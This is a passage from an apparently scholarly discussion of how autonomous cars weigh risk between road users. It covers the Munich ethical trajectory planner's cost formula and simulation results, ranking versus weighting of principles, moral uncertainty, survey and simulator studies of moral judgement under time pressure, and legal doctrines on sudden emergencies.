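Li and Okhrin found an example when they removed the part of the network that stores information from earlier moments and retrained the network in the same two ways. With the strictest limit, the ethical version of this simpler network put more risk on other people than the selfish version did (0.213 compared with 0.158), although someone who had read only the two danger measures would have predicted the opposite.

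## Combining the policies in one system

A designer could combine these policies in one car, which would keep within a risk limit, minimise expected harm and give extra weight to the worst case. But the policies sometimes conflict, and someone has to decide how the car will resolve those conflicts.

### Ranking and weighting

*Ranking* means applying one test first and using the next only to choose among the options that remain. *Weighting* means scoring every option on every test, multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

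The order of the tests in a ranking can change the outcome. Suppose a designer in the street case wants both a 1 per cent limit on the risk of seriously injuring an uninvolved person and the lowest possible expected harm. If the limit comes first, it rules out both swerves, so the car brakes in lane (option A). If expected harm comes first, only the swerve onto the pavement (option C) is left, and the limit is never applied. The early tests in a ranking therefore usually have to be pass-or-fail, so that more than one option can remain for the later tests.

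Ranking the tests can stop a car from trading safety for a faster journey, however much time it would save. But a tiny difference on a higher-ranked test then overrides a huge difference on a lower-ranked one. Weighting the tests avoids this, though a large enough gain on one test can then make up for almost any loss on another.

Gerdes and Thornton adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into an early ranking of rules for traffic collisions. Geisslinger and colleagues, who describe this ranking, object that such hierarchies tend to ignore probabilities and need a rule for every unusual case. Gerdes and Thornton also suggested combining strict constraints with weighted costs, and most later designs use both.

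### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, present open-source software that uses both methods. It plans trajectories, meaning paths with a speed at each point. Ten times a second, it generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds, estimates the risk that each would impose on each road user, and sorts them into four validity levels:

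1. *Valid*: the trajectory passes every check.
2. *Too risky*: the risk is above a set limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*.
3. *Collision*: the planned path runs into something.
4. *Physically invalid*: the car could not drive it.

The planner considers only the trajectories in the best available level and follows the one with the lowest cost. The cost covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination if there are valid trajectories, but only risk if there are none.

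Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral thesis on the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no limit but stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking.

The levels also matter in the street case. The planner counts only road users it has detected, so engineers would first have to add the possible cyclist and the possible person on the pavement. All three options would then be far above any limit that Geisslinger tested. Braking in lane would be certain to hit the pedestrian, so it would fall in the collision level, ranked below the two swerves. Applied strictly, the order of the levels would make the moral decision by ruling out braking before the planner had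 compared any harms. Yet a certain collision at 21 km/h is not obviously worse than a 5 per cent chance of a much more serious one.

### The harm model

For each road user, the planner calculates the expected harm of a collision at each moment and takes the highest value over the two seconds as that person's risk. The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go.

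Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. An earlier version of the paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), gives the change for road user 1 as

Δ*v* = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle of the collision. In the street case, if a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 6 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 5.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. A second formula turns this into a harm score between 0 and 1:

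*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

The score is the probability of an injury rated 3 or more on a standard six-point scale. The team estimated the constants from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c*₂ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit.

The model ignores age and gender, but the data contained a less obvious bias. Crashes on the driver's side appeared worse because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team made the two sides equal because the planner would otherwise have tended to hit other cars on the passenger's side.

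### Four principles in one cost

The risk cost combines four principles:

Risk cost = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*S*

| Term | Principle | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Keep total risk low | Sum of everyone's risks *R*, divided by the number of road users |
| *E* | Spread risk equally | Average difference in risk between two road users |
| *M* | Avoid the worst case | (Largest harm *H* to anyone)^*γ*, however unlikely |
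| *S* | Hold people responsible | Sum of *r* × *R* for each road user |

The exponent *γ*, which is at least 1, shrinks the worst-case term. That term leaves out the probabilities, which are usually tiny, so it would otherwise be much larger than the others. The number *r*, from 0 to just below 1, measures a road user's responsibility for the danger. It rises if they break traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because their vehicles are dangerous to others.

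The responsibility term reduces the weight the planner gives to a responsible person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say that it never makes the car try to increase that risk for no benefit, but the formula they print does not guarantee this. The formula divides total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. With two road users, the planner counts half of each person's risk, then subtracts *r* times the responsible person's full risk. If *r* is 0.6, these two terms together reward the car for increasing that person's risk. Geisslinger recognises that the deduction could exceed the other costs. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would remove this fault.

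Geisslinger gives three invented cases to show why no principle is enough on its own. In each case, only one principle favours option X, and many people would probably prefer option Y.

| Case | Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total risk | Difference in risk | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | No risk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Y | 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 |
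| 2 | X | Certain harm of 1.0 | Certain harm of 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Y | 10% chance of harm 0.1 | No risk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | X | Certain harm of 0.6 | Certain harm of 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Y | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

Minimising total risk alone leads to X in case 1, equality alone leads to X in case 2, and avoiding the worst case alone leads to X in case 3. Combining the three with equal weights and *γ* = 1 leads to Y in cases 1 and 2, as intended. But it still leads to X in case 3, where X has a cost of 0.42 and Y has a cost of 0.50, and a higher *γ* widens the gap. In a weighted sum, one principle can outweigh two others if the options differ enough on it.

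### What the simulations found

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, using weights from an online survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst case. The table shows the sum of the harm scores from all the simulated collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists are also included under "all others".

| Version of the planner | Automated car | All others | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
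|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish (only the car's own risk) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish version, the combined version cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 per cent but total harm by only 2 per cent. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 rise for the automated car, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the automated car.

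The combined version also performed almost the same as minimising total risk alone, even though equality and the worst case together made up 47 per cent of the weight. A term's influence depends on more than its weight, because the terms differ in size and often favour the same path. Avoiding the worst case was a poor policy by itself and led to nearly as much total harm as ignoring risk.

Small differences in the table mean little, because collisions were few and the gap of 0.08 between 1.50 and 1.58 is less than one serious injury. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult. The other vehicles followed fixed paths without reacting to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term.

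Adding the maximum acceptable risk made a bigger difference. As the limit fell from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, the total harm from the combined version fell from 14.13 to 12.00, which is 21 per cent less than with no limit. With a limit of one in a million, the harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests it rose because slowing down or stopping can cause a crash in the simulation, where the vehicles behind never brake. Real drivers usually would brake, so the best limit on a road may be different.

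### From simulation to the road

The planner had not run in a real car when Geisslinger submitted the thesis in October 2023. The next step was to put the ethical functions on EDGAR, a Volkswagen van that the Technical University of Munich had converted into a research vehicle.

One obstacle was speed. On a laptop processor, the prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, plus 107 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users and work out where they could legally go. Even 25 trajectories would take about 175 milliseconds in total, but the planner is supposed to start again every 100. Combining the principles took hardly any of this time. Most of the extra computation was for estimating risks, which any policy based on expected harm would also have to do. Geisslinger expected faster code and parallel processing to solve the problem.

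Later work has developed the idea in other ways. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) proposes a decision model for hazardous traffic situations and lists the value-laden terms that engineers would still have to define. Li and Okhrin's learned driving policy uses a similar measure of danger, but they too tested it only in simulation.

### Whether the principles belong together

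Borrowing principles from different moral theories raises the questions of whether each principle still makes sense outside its original context and what to do when the principles conflict.

The worst-case term is an example of a principle used outside its original context. Its designers trace it to Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles for a whole society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. In the planner, the "worst-off" person is whoever could suffer the gravest injury in the next two seconds, however unlikely that injury is. Rawls's reasons for helping the worst-off in society do not obviously apply to that person. The term could still be a sensible precaution, but it needs a separate justification.

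The planner combines the principles because each goes wrong alone, so conflict between them is less of a problem in itself. They led to similar paths in most scenarios, though in some the preferred positions after two seconds were more than ten metres apart. The bigger problem is that none of the principles specifies how much total safety to give up for a fairer distribution. Medical ethicists have long had a similar dispute over Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, which critics called a checklist with no underlying theory to settle conflicts. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, cite books from both sides of that dispute alongside the Munich planner.

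In the thesis, Geisslinger answers this kind of criticism by saying that philosophers tend to look for a complete and consistent theory, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists, and offers the planner as a first suggestion. This is a good reason to prefer the planner to software that ignores other people's risk, but it gives little reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

### Ranking people's claims

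*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) relies more on ranking. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injuries would be. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how important the public thinks it is to protect that kind of person. In the paper's example, young pedestrians rank first and adult car passengers last.

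A *moral profile* then determines how the car weighs its passengers' safety against everyone else's when it cannot avoid a collision. *Risk-averse altruism* protects the highest-ranked road user unless doing so would put the passengers at severe risk. *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers unless doing so would put someone of higher rank at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed is above a threshold, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for someone in a head-on car crash.

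Evans and colleagues apply the profiles to a car that must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the "altruistic" car protects them and hits the pedestrian, a child. The "egoistic" car hits the wall because the child, who ranks higher, would otherwise be at severe risk. Somewhere between the two speeds, a very slight increase in speed would make the altruistic car hit the child instead of the wall.

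Adding up the expected harms avoids this reversal, but it also requires a decision about what to count. If each vehicle counts once, hitting the wall has the lowest total at both speeds. But the automated car has three people in it and the other car has two, so if each person counts once, hitting the pedestrian has the lowest total at both speeds.

Ranking people by age would break the German Ethics Commission's ban on distinguishing between them by personal features. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that designers could rank types of road user by vulnerability instead.

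A later chapter, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), shows how valences could also serve as weights. One of its rules adds up everyone's expected harm, weighted by valence. With equal valences, the car in the street case would swerve onto the pavement under this rule. Another rule, inspired by Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm to anyone, but only after ruling out breaches of the traffic code and danger to people who weren't involved. Those exclusions would leave only braking in lane.

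### How the weights decide the street case

Scoring each option by a weighted average of its expected harm and its worst harm, as a cautious designer might, shows how much depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight of the worst harm:

Score = (1 − *w*) × expected harm + *w* × worst harm

The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Braking in lane (A) always scores 0.18, because its harm is the same in every situation. Swerving into the oncoming lane (B) scores 0.11 + 0.51*w*, and swerving onto the pavement (C) scores 0.075 + 0.855*w*.

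| Weight of the worst case | A: brake in lane | B: oncoming lane | C: pavement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.075 | C |
| 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.118 | C |
| 0.12 | 0.180 | 0.171 | 0.178 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.212 | 0.246 | A |

The system chooses option C if *w* is below about 0.10, B if *w* is between about 0.10 and 0.14, and A if *w* is higher. Three manufacturers could agree on every probability, every harm score and both principles, and all truthfully advertise that their cars "minimise harm while guarding against the worst case", but their cars could still choose three different options because they use different values of *w*.

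Technical settings can have the same effect. If the designer squares the worst harm, as the Munich planner would with *γ* = 2, B wins at weights from about 0.07 to 0.17. At a weight of 0.15, squaring would make the car swerve into the oncoming lane instead of braking in its own lane. The choice also depends on the estimated probabilities. If the chance of someone being on the pavement is 8 per cent instead of 5, C wins only when *w* is below about 0.025. To know what a car will do, a regulator therefore needs the whole formula and the estimates that go into it, as well as the weights.

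### When nobody knows which moral theory is right

Evans and colleagues present their adjustable profiles as a response to moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is correct. But a designer with this uncertainty also doesn't know how to adjust the profile.

One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, at least where theories can be compared. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports it. For each option, the designer multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds up the results. The designer picks the option with the highest total.

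Suppose a designer in the street case is undecided between two views. The first is that only expected harm matters. The second is that a serious injury to an uninvolved person is ten times as bad as the same injury to the pedestrian.

| Option | Badness if only expected harm matters | Badness if harm to uninvolved people counts ten times |
|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B: oncoming lane | 0.11 | 0.92 |
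| C: pavement | 0.075 | 0.48 |

If *p* is the designer's confidence in the stricter view, swerving onto the pavement has an expected badness of 0.075 + 0.405*p*, and braking has 0.18 whatever *p* is. The car should therefore brake if *p* is above about 26 per cent. If the stricter view counted such harm 100 times over, the threshold would fall to about 2.4 per cent. If it prohibited the swerve absolutely, with infinite badness, any confidence in it would be enough. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, because the theory with the most extreme stakes determines the decision.

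The calculation also assumes that both theories measure badness in the same units. Dividing all the stricter view's figures by ten would not change its ranking of the options or the ratios between their scores. Yet the designer would then need to be 78 per cent confident in that view, instead of 26 per cent, before the car should brake. One solution is to rescale the theories so that their scores vary equally, which gives a threshold of 71 per cent. But if the designer deletes option B, which is not the best on either view, the same method gives 50 per cent.

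Another reason to reject this approach for decisions about acceptable risk is that the theories disagree partly about how to treat risk, and taking a weighted average already favours one answer. A designer who is unsure whether to minimise expected harm or follow maximin cannot settle the question neutrally by minimising expected badness. The approach also treats a right not to be endangered as one consideration that others can outweigh. Finally, the designer is deciding about other people's safety, and a person injured on the pavement could reasonably ask why their protection was weaker because an engineer was only 20 per cent confident in their rights.

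The simplest alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be correct. This avoids comparing the theories' units, but it ignores how much is at stake under each theory. A designer who was 51 per cent confident in minimising expected harm would have the car swerve even if swerving was monstrous according to the other view. The result can also depend on whether the designer counts two similar theories as one.

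A designer could also imagine a *moral parliament*, an idea Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over many decisions at once. This suits a manufacturer, who has to set a whole policy. For example, delegates who care most about uninvolved people might accept a few risky swerves in return for much lower speeds beside parked cars. But the designer still has to decide how many delegates each theory gets and guess what bargain they would strike.

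A more practical approach starts with measures that every plausible theory supports, such as slowing down beside parked cars. For the conflicts that remain, a regulator could set the weights through a public process instead of relying on one designer's confidence in each theory. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to make these decisions, whether it wants to or not.

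## Taking the weights from people's judgements

The Munich planner takes its weights from an online survey. But a driver with one second to steer might choose differently from the same person filling in a questionnaire, so a designer has to decide whether to trust people's split-second choices, their considered answers, or neither.

### Quick and slow answers

Many experiments on speed and moral judgement test the *dual-process theory* of the psychologist Joshua Greene. According to the theory, people's first reaction to the idea of harming someone is emotional and makes them refuse. They approve of harming one person to save several only if slower reasoning overrides that reaction. If this is right, weights taken from hurried choices would favour prohibitions, and weights taken from considered choices would favour minimising harm.

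Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tested the theory by giving people a second task. As *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes it, participants read each dilemma as it appeared letter by letter on a screen, with a stream of digits scrolling underneath. In one condition they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed people when they approved of the sacrifice but not when they refused. However, as Suter and Hertwig (2011) point out in *Time and moral judgment*, it did not make approval less common.

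Suter and Hertwig directly varied how much time people had to answer. They gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas, which typically set one person's rights against the good of a larger number, and asked whether a proposed act was morally right. One group had eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In a second experiment, they told 80 students either to answer as quickly and intuitively as possible or to take as long as they liked. The table gives the share of "no" answers, which rejected the act.

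| Type of dilemma | 8 seconds | 3 minutes | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, with harm as a means | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal, with harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the first row are statistically significant. That row covers three dilemmas in which someone directly harms a person as a means to an end, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Swerving onto a pavement is different because injuring the person there does not help save the pedestrian. The students also spent nearly half a minute reading each dilemma before the clock started, whereas a driver has no time to study the situation first.

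A much larger experiment found no such effect. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports that 543 people under time pressure chose the act that saved more lives in 48.6 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for 559 people who had to wait. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to what Greene's theory predicts.

Across 68 experiments on time pressure, mental load, tiredness and instructions to reflect, with about 14,000 participants, the average effect is in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). If half of hurried people approved of a sacrifice, an effect of that size would mean that 52 or 53 per cent of unhurried people did. Small experiments with contrary results also seem to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to zero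 or slightly below.

*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. A designer therefore cannot assume that people's considered answers will favour minimising harm.

### Seconds to steer

Simulators come closer to a real emergency because people have to act instead of giving an opinion. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people drove a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants used arrow keys to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals and people. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

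In some trials one lane was empty, so the right choice was obvious. Participants still hit the obstacle in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had four seconds, and in 12.0 per cent when they had one. A random choice would be wrong half the time, so the 12 per cent error rate suggests that nearly a quarter of the one-second choices were effectively guesses. This estimate is rough because only about 100 trials at each speed included an empty lane.

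Participants' choices between obstacles were also less consistent when they had less time. A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted about 92 per cent of the four-second choices but only 81 per cent of the one-second choices. Participants were slightly reluctant to change lanes when they had four seconds, but not when they had one, so the preference for inaction in this experiment was not a reflex.

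Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) similarly found, in *How does the method change what we measure?*, that participants' preference for saving younger people weakened when they had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to choose. With about four seconds, they chose much as people did with unlimited time. The researchers could not tell whether the hurried participants had pressed the wrong key, misjudged somebody's age or run out of time to think about the moral question. If mistakes were the cause, weights based on the hurried choices would understate how much people cared about age.

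Most of these choices were between single obstacles, so they are weak evidence about whether haste stops people from saving the greater number. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) tested this in a driving simulator in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), the 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43 per cent hit the one.

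Hurried drivers may still be trying to minimise harm. When the drivers could avoid the five without hitting anyone, only 62.5 per cent managed it, and the rest can hardly have thought it right to run over five people needlessly. Samuel and colleagues found that drivers short of time were less likely to glance to either side, so some probably never saw the safe route.

When people in a virtual trolley experiment had about four seconds to choose, nearly nine in ten saved the five. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a simulator study of 31 undergraduates, also found that participants saved the greater number more often when they had more time. They tended to steer right rather than left, which is hard to interpret as a moral preference.

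Time therefore seems to matter more in simulators than in questionnaires, probably because drivers need it to see what is there and to steer. But the results are not all consistent. In one experiment described by Pucci and Gagliardi, 60 people on a virtual mountain road had to choose between their own life and a pedestrian's, and they sacrificed themselves more often with five seconds to decide than with thirty.

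How people are asked can affect their judgements more than how long they have to answer. In one pair of experiments, 10 to 20 per cent of people said in a questionnaire that they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but 63 to 70 per cent did so in virtual reality. However, in Sütfeld and colleagues' 2019 experiments, people responded to traffic dilemmas in much the same way in text as in virtual reality.

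### Considered answers

The Moral Machine, created at MIT, is the best-known survey of how people think automated cars should choose. Respondents see drawings of a car that cannot avoid killing someone and choose which of two outcomes they prefer. They most strongly preferred saving people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also favoured people who were obeying the law, people of higher social status, the physically fit and women. They slightly preferred inaction.

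The survey's main weakness is that respondents know who will die under each option, so their answers cannot show how they would weigh a certain but moderate injury against a 5 per cent chance of a grave one, as the street case requires. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) adds that a choice between two outcomes may push people into picking a "least worse" option that they don't really support. Such a choice also hides their reasons. Somebody might save a child because children are less able to get out of the way, or because they have lived less of their lives.

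Other researchers have included risk. Pucci and Gagliardi describe four experiments in which a total of 681 people chose whether an automated car should swerve into a wall, endangering its driver, or carry on, endangering five pedestrians. The participants knew the probability of injury to the driver and to the pedestrians. They were more willing to choose the wall when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high, so they could take probabilities into account. But they were also more willing to choose it when they heard that other people had, which suggests that many of them had no settled view.

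Gros and colleagues asked people what a car should consider, instead of whom it should hit. They described traffic scenes to 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a university campus. Some scenes were critical, with lives at stake, and others were ordinary driving. Participants rated how relevant each consideration was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The ratings for four considerations differed clearly between the critical and ordinary scenes.

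| Consideration | Critical scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Social status had the lowest rating in both, although it had influenced choices in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights in a car's decision formula may need to depend on how critical the situation is.

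That is possible, but fixed weights could produce the same pattern. Suppose a formula counts a serious injury as 1,000 and a dented door as 1. If a manoeuvre has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the injury adds 0.1 to the total, so the dent matters more. If the chance is one in ten, the injury adds 100 and the dent is irrelevant. A person with these weights would reasonably rate damage to the car as relevant in the first scene and irrelevant in the second. Changing the weights as well would count the danger twice, and engineers would have to define when a situation becomes critical.

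Researchers can also survey people with more practice in moral reasoning. NC State (2025) describes a study in which 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged drivers' decisions in traffic scenarios. The researchers also measured which ethical framework each participant favoured. Philosophers may be better than most people at explaining their answers, but they have no special right to decide what risks others should face.

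### A car trained on two people's preferences

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a driving program directly on people's preferences. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision and the program could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the one they considered more ethical.

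A *reward model* learned from these comparisons to give each action a score. The further apart two scores were, the more likely a rater was to prefer the action with the higher one. The driving program then practised choosing actions that earned a high reward, weighted 70 per cent on the reward model's score and 30 per cent on fixed safety rules.

Mbrice and colleagues trained the program on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. It chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 17 of those 40 (42.5 per cent). A version trained without the raters reached a peak of 90.3 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the raters, who they say preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm towards someone else. They think the program learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

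The results do not establish this. The program never swerved left, although that was the least harmful action in half of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of them without learning anything. A bias against intervening cannot explain the failure, because the program did swerve right. The researchers also report that the reward model fitted noise in the raters' answers. The 42.5 per cent figure doesn't show how well the program learned the raters' views, because the researchers compared its choices with the casualty-minimising action instead of with the raters' own choices in new scenarios.

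Even a program that learned those views perfectly would reflect only two people. If a quarter of the public held some opinion, two raters picked at random would both hold it about one time in 16, and a minority view would then look unanimous. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their findings apply only to this pair. The study does show how easily a fault in training can be mistaken for a moral preference.

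### Whether these judgements should count

Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) argue that moral judgement varies so much with context that a car's policy should be based on human decisions made in the same context. In a commentary on the paper, Keeling (2017) objects that how people choose is not evidence of how a car ought to choose. Like Nyholm and Smids, Keeling stresses that designers, unlike drivers, don't have to choose under the pressure of a crash, and so expects them to do better. Keeling would start from a well-developed moral theory, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that we should act on principles people could justify to one another).

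Keeling's point about pressure is a strong reason not to copy one-second choices. A car that copied them would sometimes hit a pedestrian when the other lane was empty. Hardly anyone has experience of choosing whom to hit, so these reflexes are unlikely to contain the lessons of experience, as the trained habits that Hare recommends can. Hare also wanted people to examine their habits at leisure. Data on reflexes are more useful for predicting what other drivers will do.

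Keeling's alternative is incomplete, though, because a moral theory may not supply the numbers a car needs. Contractualism, for example, does not obviously imply that the worst case should get 5 per cent of the weight rather than 20, but in the street case that difference determines whether the car swerves or brakes.

Considered public judgements could help fill this gap. The people who bear the risks have a claim to a say in how cars distribute them. A policy that most people find outrageous may also fail in practice, because customers could refuse to buy the cars or voters could ban them. Any lives the cars would have saved would then be lost.

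Critics can object that popularity doesn't make a policy right, and a hundred people surveyed on a campus have no authority to decide for everyone else. These are good reasons to treat surveys as advice. Gros and colleagues leave the final choice of considerations to legislators, who still need to know what the public thinks.

Bias is a more serious problem. The German Ethics Commission forbids cars to choose victims by age or gender, but many respondents want them to. Researchers could ask only about permitted factors, such as how much risk a bystander should face. This would exclude some moral limits from the vote, as democracies already do with basic rights. Similar limits could stop a majority of drivers from shifting risk onto a minority of cyclists.

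Even without bias, an average can lead to a policy that nobody wants. Suppose that in the street case half the public would give the worst case no weight, which makes the car swerve onto the pavement, and the other half would give it 24 per cent, which makes the car brake in lane. The average, 12 per cent, makes the car swerve into the oncoming lane. Legislators would do better to choose between the two policies people support, or to lower the car's speed so that it needs neither.

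### Asking about risk

Surveys would be more useful if they asked about risk directly. In the street case, researchers could ask how likely it would have to be that someone is on the pavement before the car should brake in lane instead of swerving there. Suppose a respondent's answer is *q*. At that probability the respondent considers the two options equally bad. If *w* is the weight they give to injuring an uninvolved person, then

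0.03 + 0.90*qw* = 0.18, so *w* = 1/(6*q*)

A respondent who would switch to braking at about 17 per cent weights the person on the pavement and the pedestrian equally. One who would switch at 5 per cent gives the person on the pavement 3.3 times as much weight as the pedestrian, and at 2 per cent, 8.3 times as much.

People find small probabilities hard to judge, yet answers of 1 per cent and 2 per cent give weights that differ by a factor of two. Researchers could check the answers by repeating the question with different injuries, and could let respondents hear opposing arguments and revise their answers. Some respondents would probably reject swerving however small the risk. No finite weight represents their view, so researchers should report it separately, as support for a prohibition.

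## Testing the policy before release and judging it after a crash

After a designer sets the weights, other people have to judge the resulting policy, first when they decide whether to allow the car on the road and again if it hurts somebody. Courts have long judged how people act in emergencies, but most of those people had no time to think.

### How the law judges people who had no time

Under the *sudden emergency doctrine* in American law, a person who faces a sudden danger is not negligent merely because their choice looks poor afterwards. The court asks what a reasonable person might have done under the same pressure. The doctrine does not protect people whose own carelessness caused the emergency, or who should have anticipated the danger and prepared for it. Several states no longer give juries a separate instruction on the doctrine, because the ordinary standard of reasonable care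 already takes the circumstances into account.

A human driver in the street case could use the doctrine to defend a swerve onto the pavement. It would be less useful for defending the driver's speed if the pedestrian came out from between parked cars, since drivers should expect that.

The law of self-defence makes a similar allowance. In *Brown v. United States* (1921), the defendant had shot a man who was attacking him with a knife, and the trial judge had told the jury he had a duty to retreat if he safely could. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". A person under attack does not have to stop to consider whether a reasonable man might have escaped instead.

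In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered how far back a court should look. Roberto Felix, a police officer, had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and two seconds later started shooting into the car, killing Barnes. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled in his favour.

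The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. It held that the inquiry into whether force was reasonable "has no time limit", and that a court cannot consider all the circumstances while wearing "chronological blinders". Earlier events can help either side. In a previous case, a chase that lasted more than five minutes and sometimes exceeded 100 mph had helped justify shots at a car that had almost stopped. The Court sent Barnes's case back without deciding whether the shooting was reasonable. It also left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, such as jumping onto a moving car, should count against him.

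Four of the justices also warned that judges should not assess an officer's response to a fleeing driver with the "20/20 vision of hindsight". They reasoned that the officer can let the car go, chase it, shoot at its tyres or try to jump on, and each option endangers somebody. This warning is compatible with the main ruling, because a court can look at what happened well before the shot and still ask only what the officer knew at the time.

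### What a designer can borrow from this

Courts make allowances for a lack of time and for a lack of knowledge. A designer who had months to choose a policy can claim only a lack of knowledge. The German Ethics Commission noted in its Rule 8 that a court may show leniency to a driver who killed one person to save others, but neither that leniency nor Holmes's reasoning applies to a designer who chose the car's response in advance.

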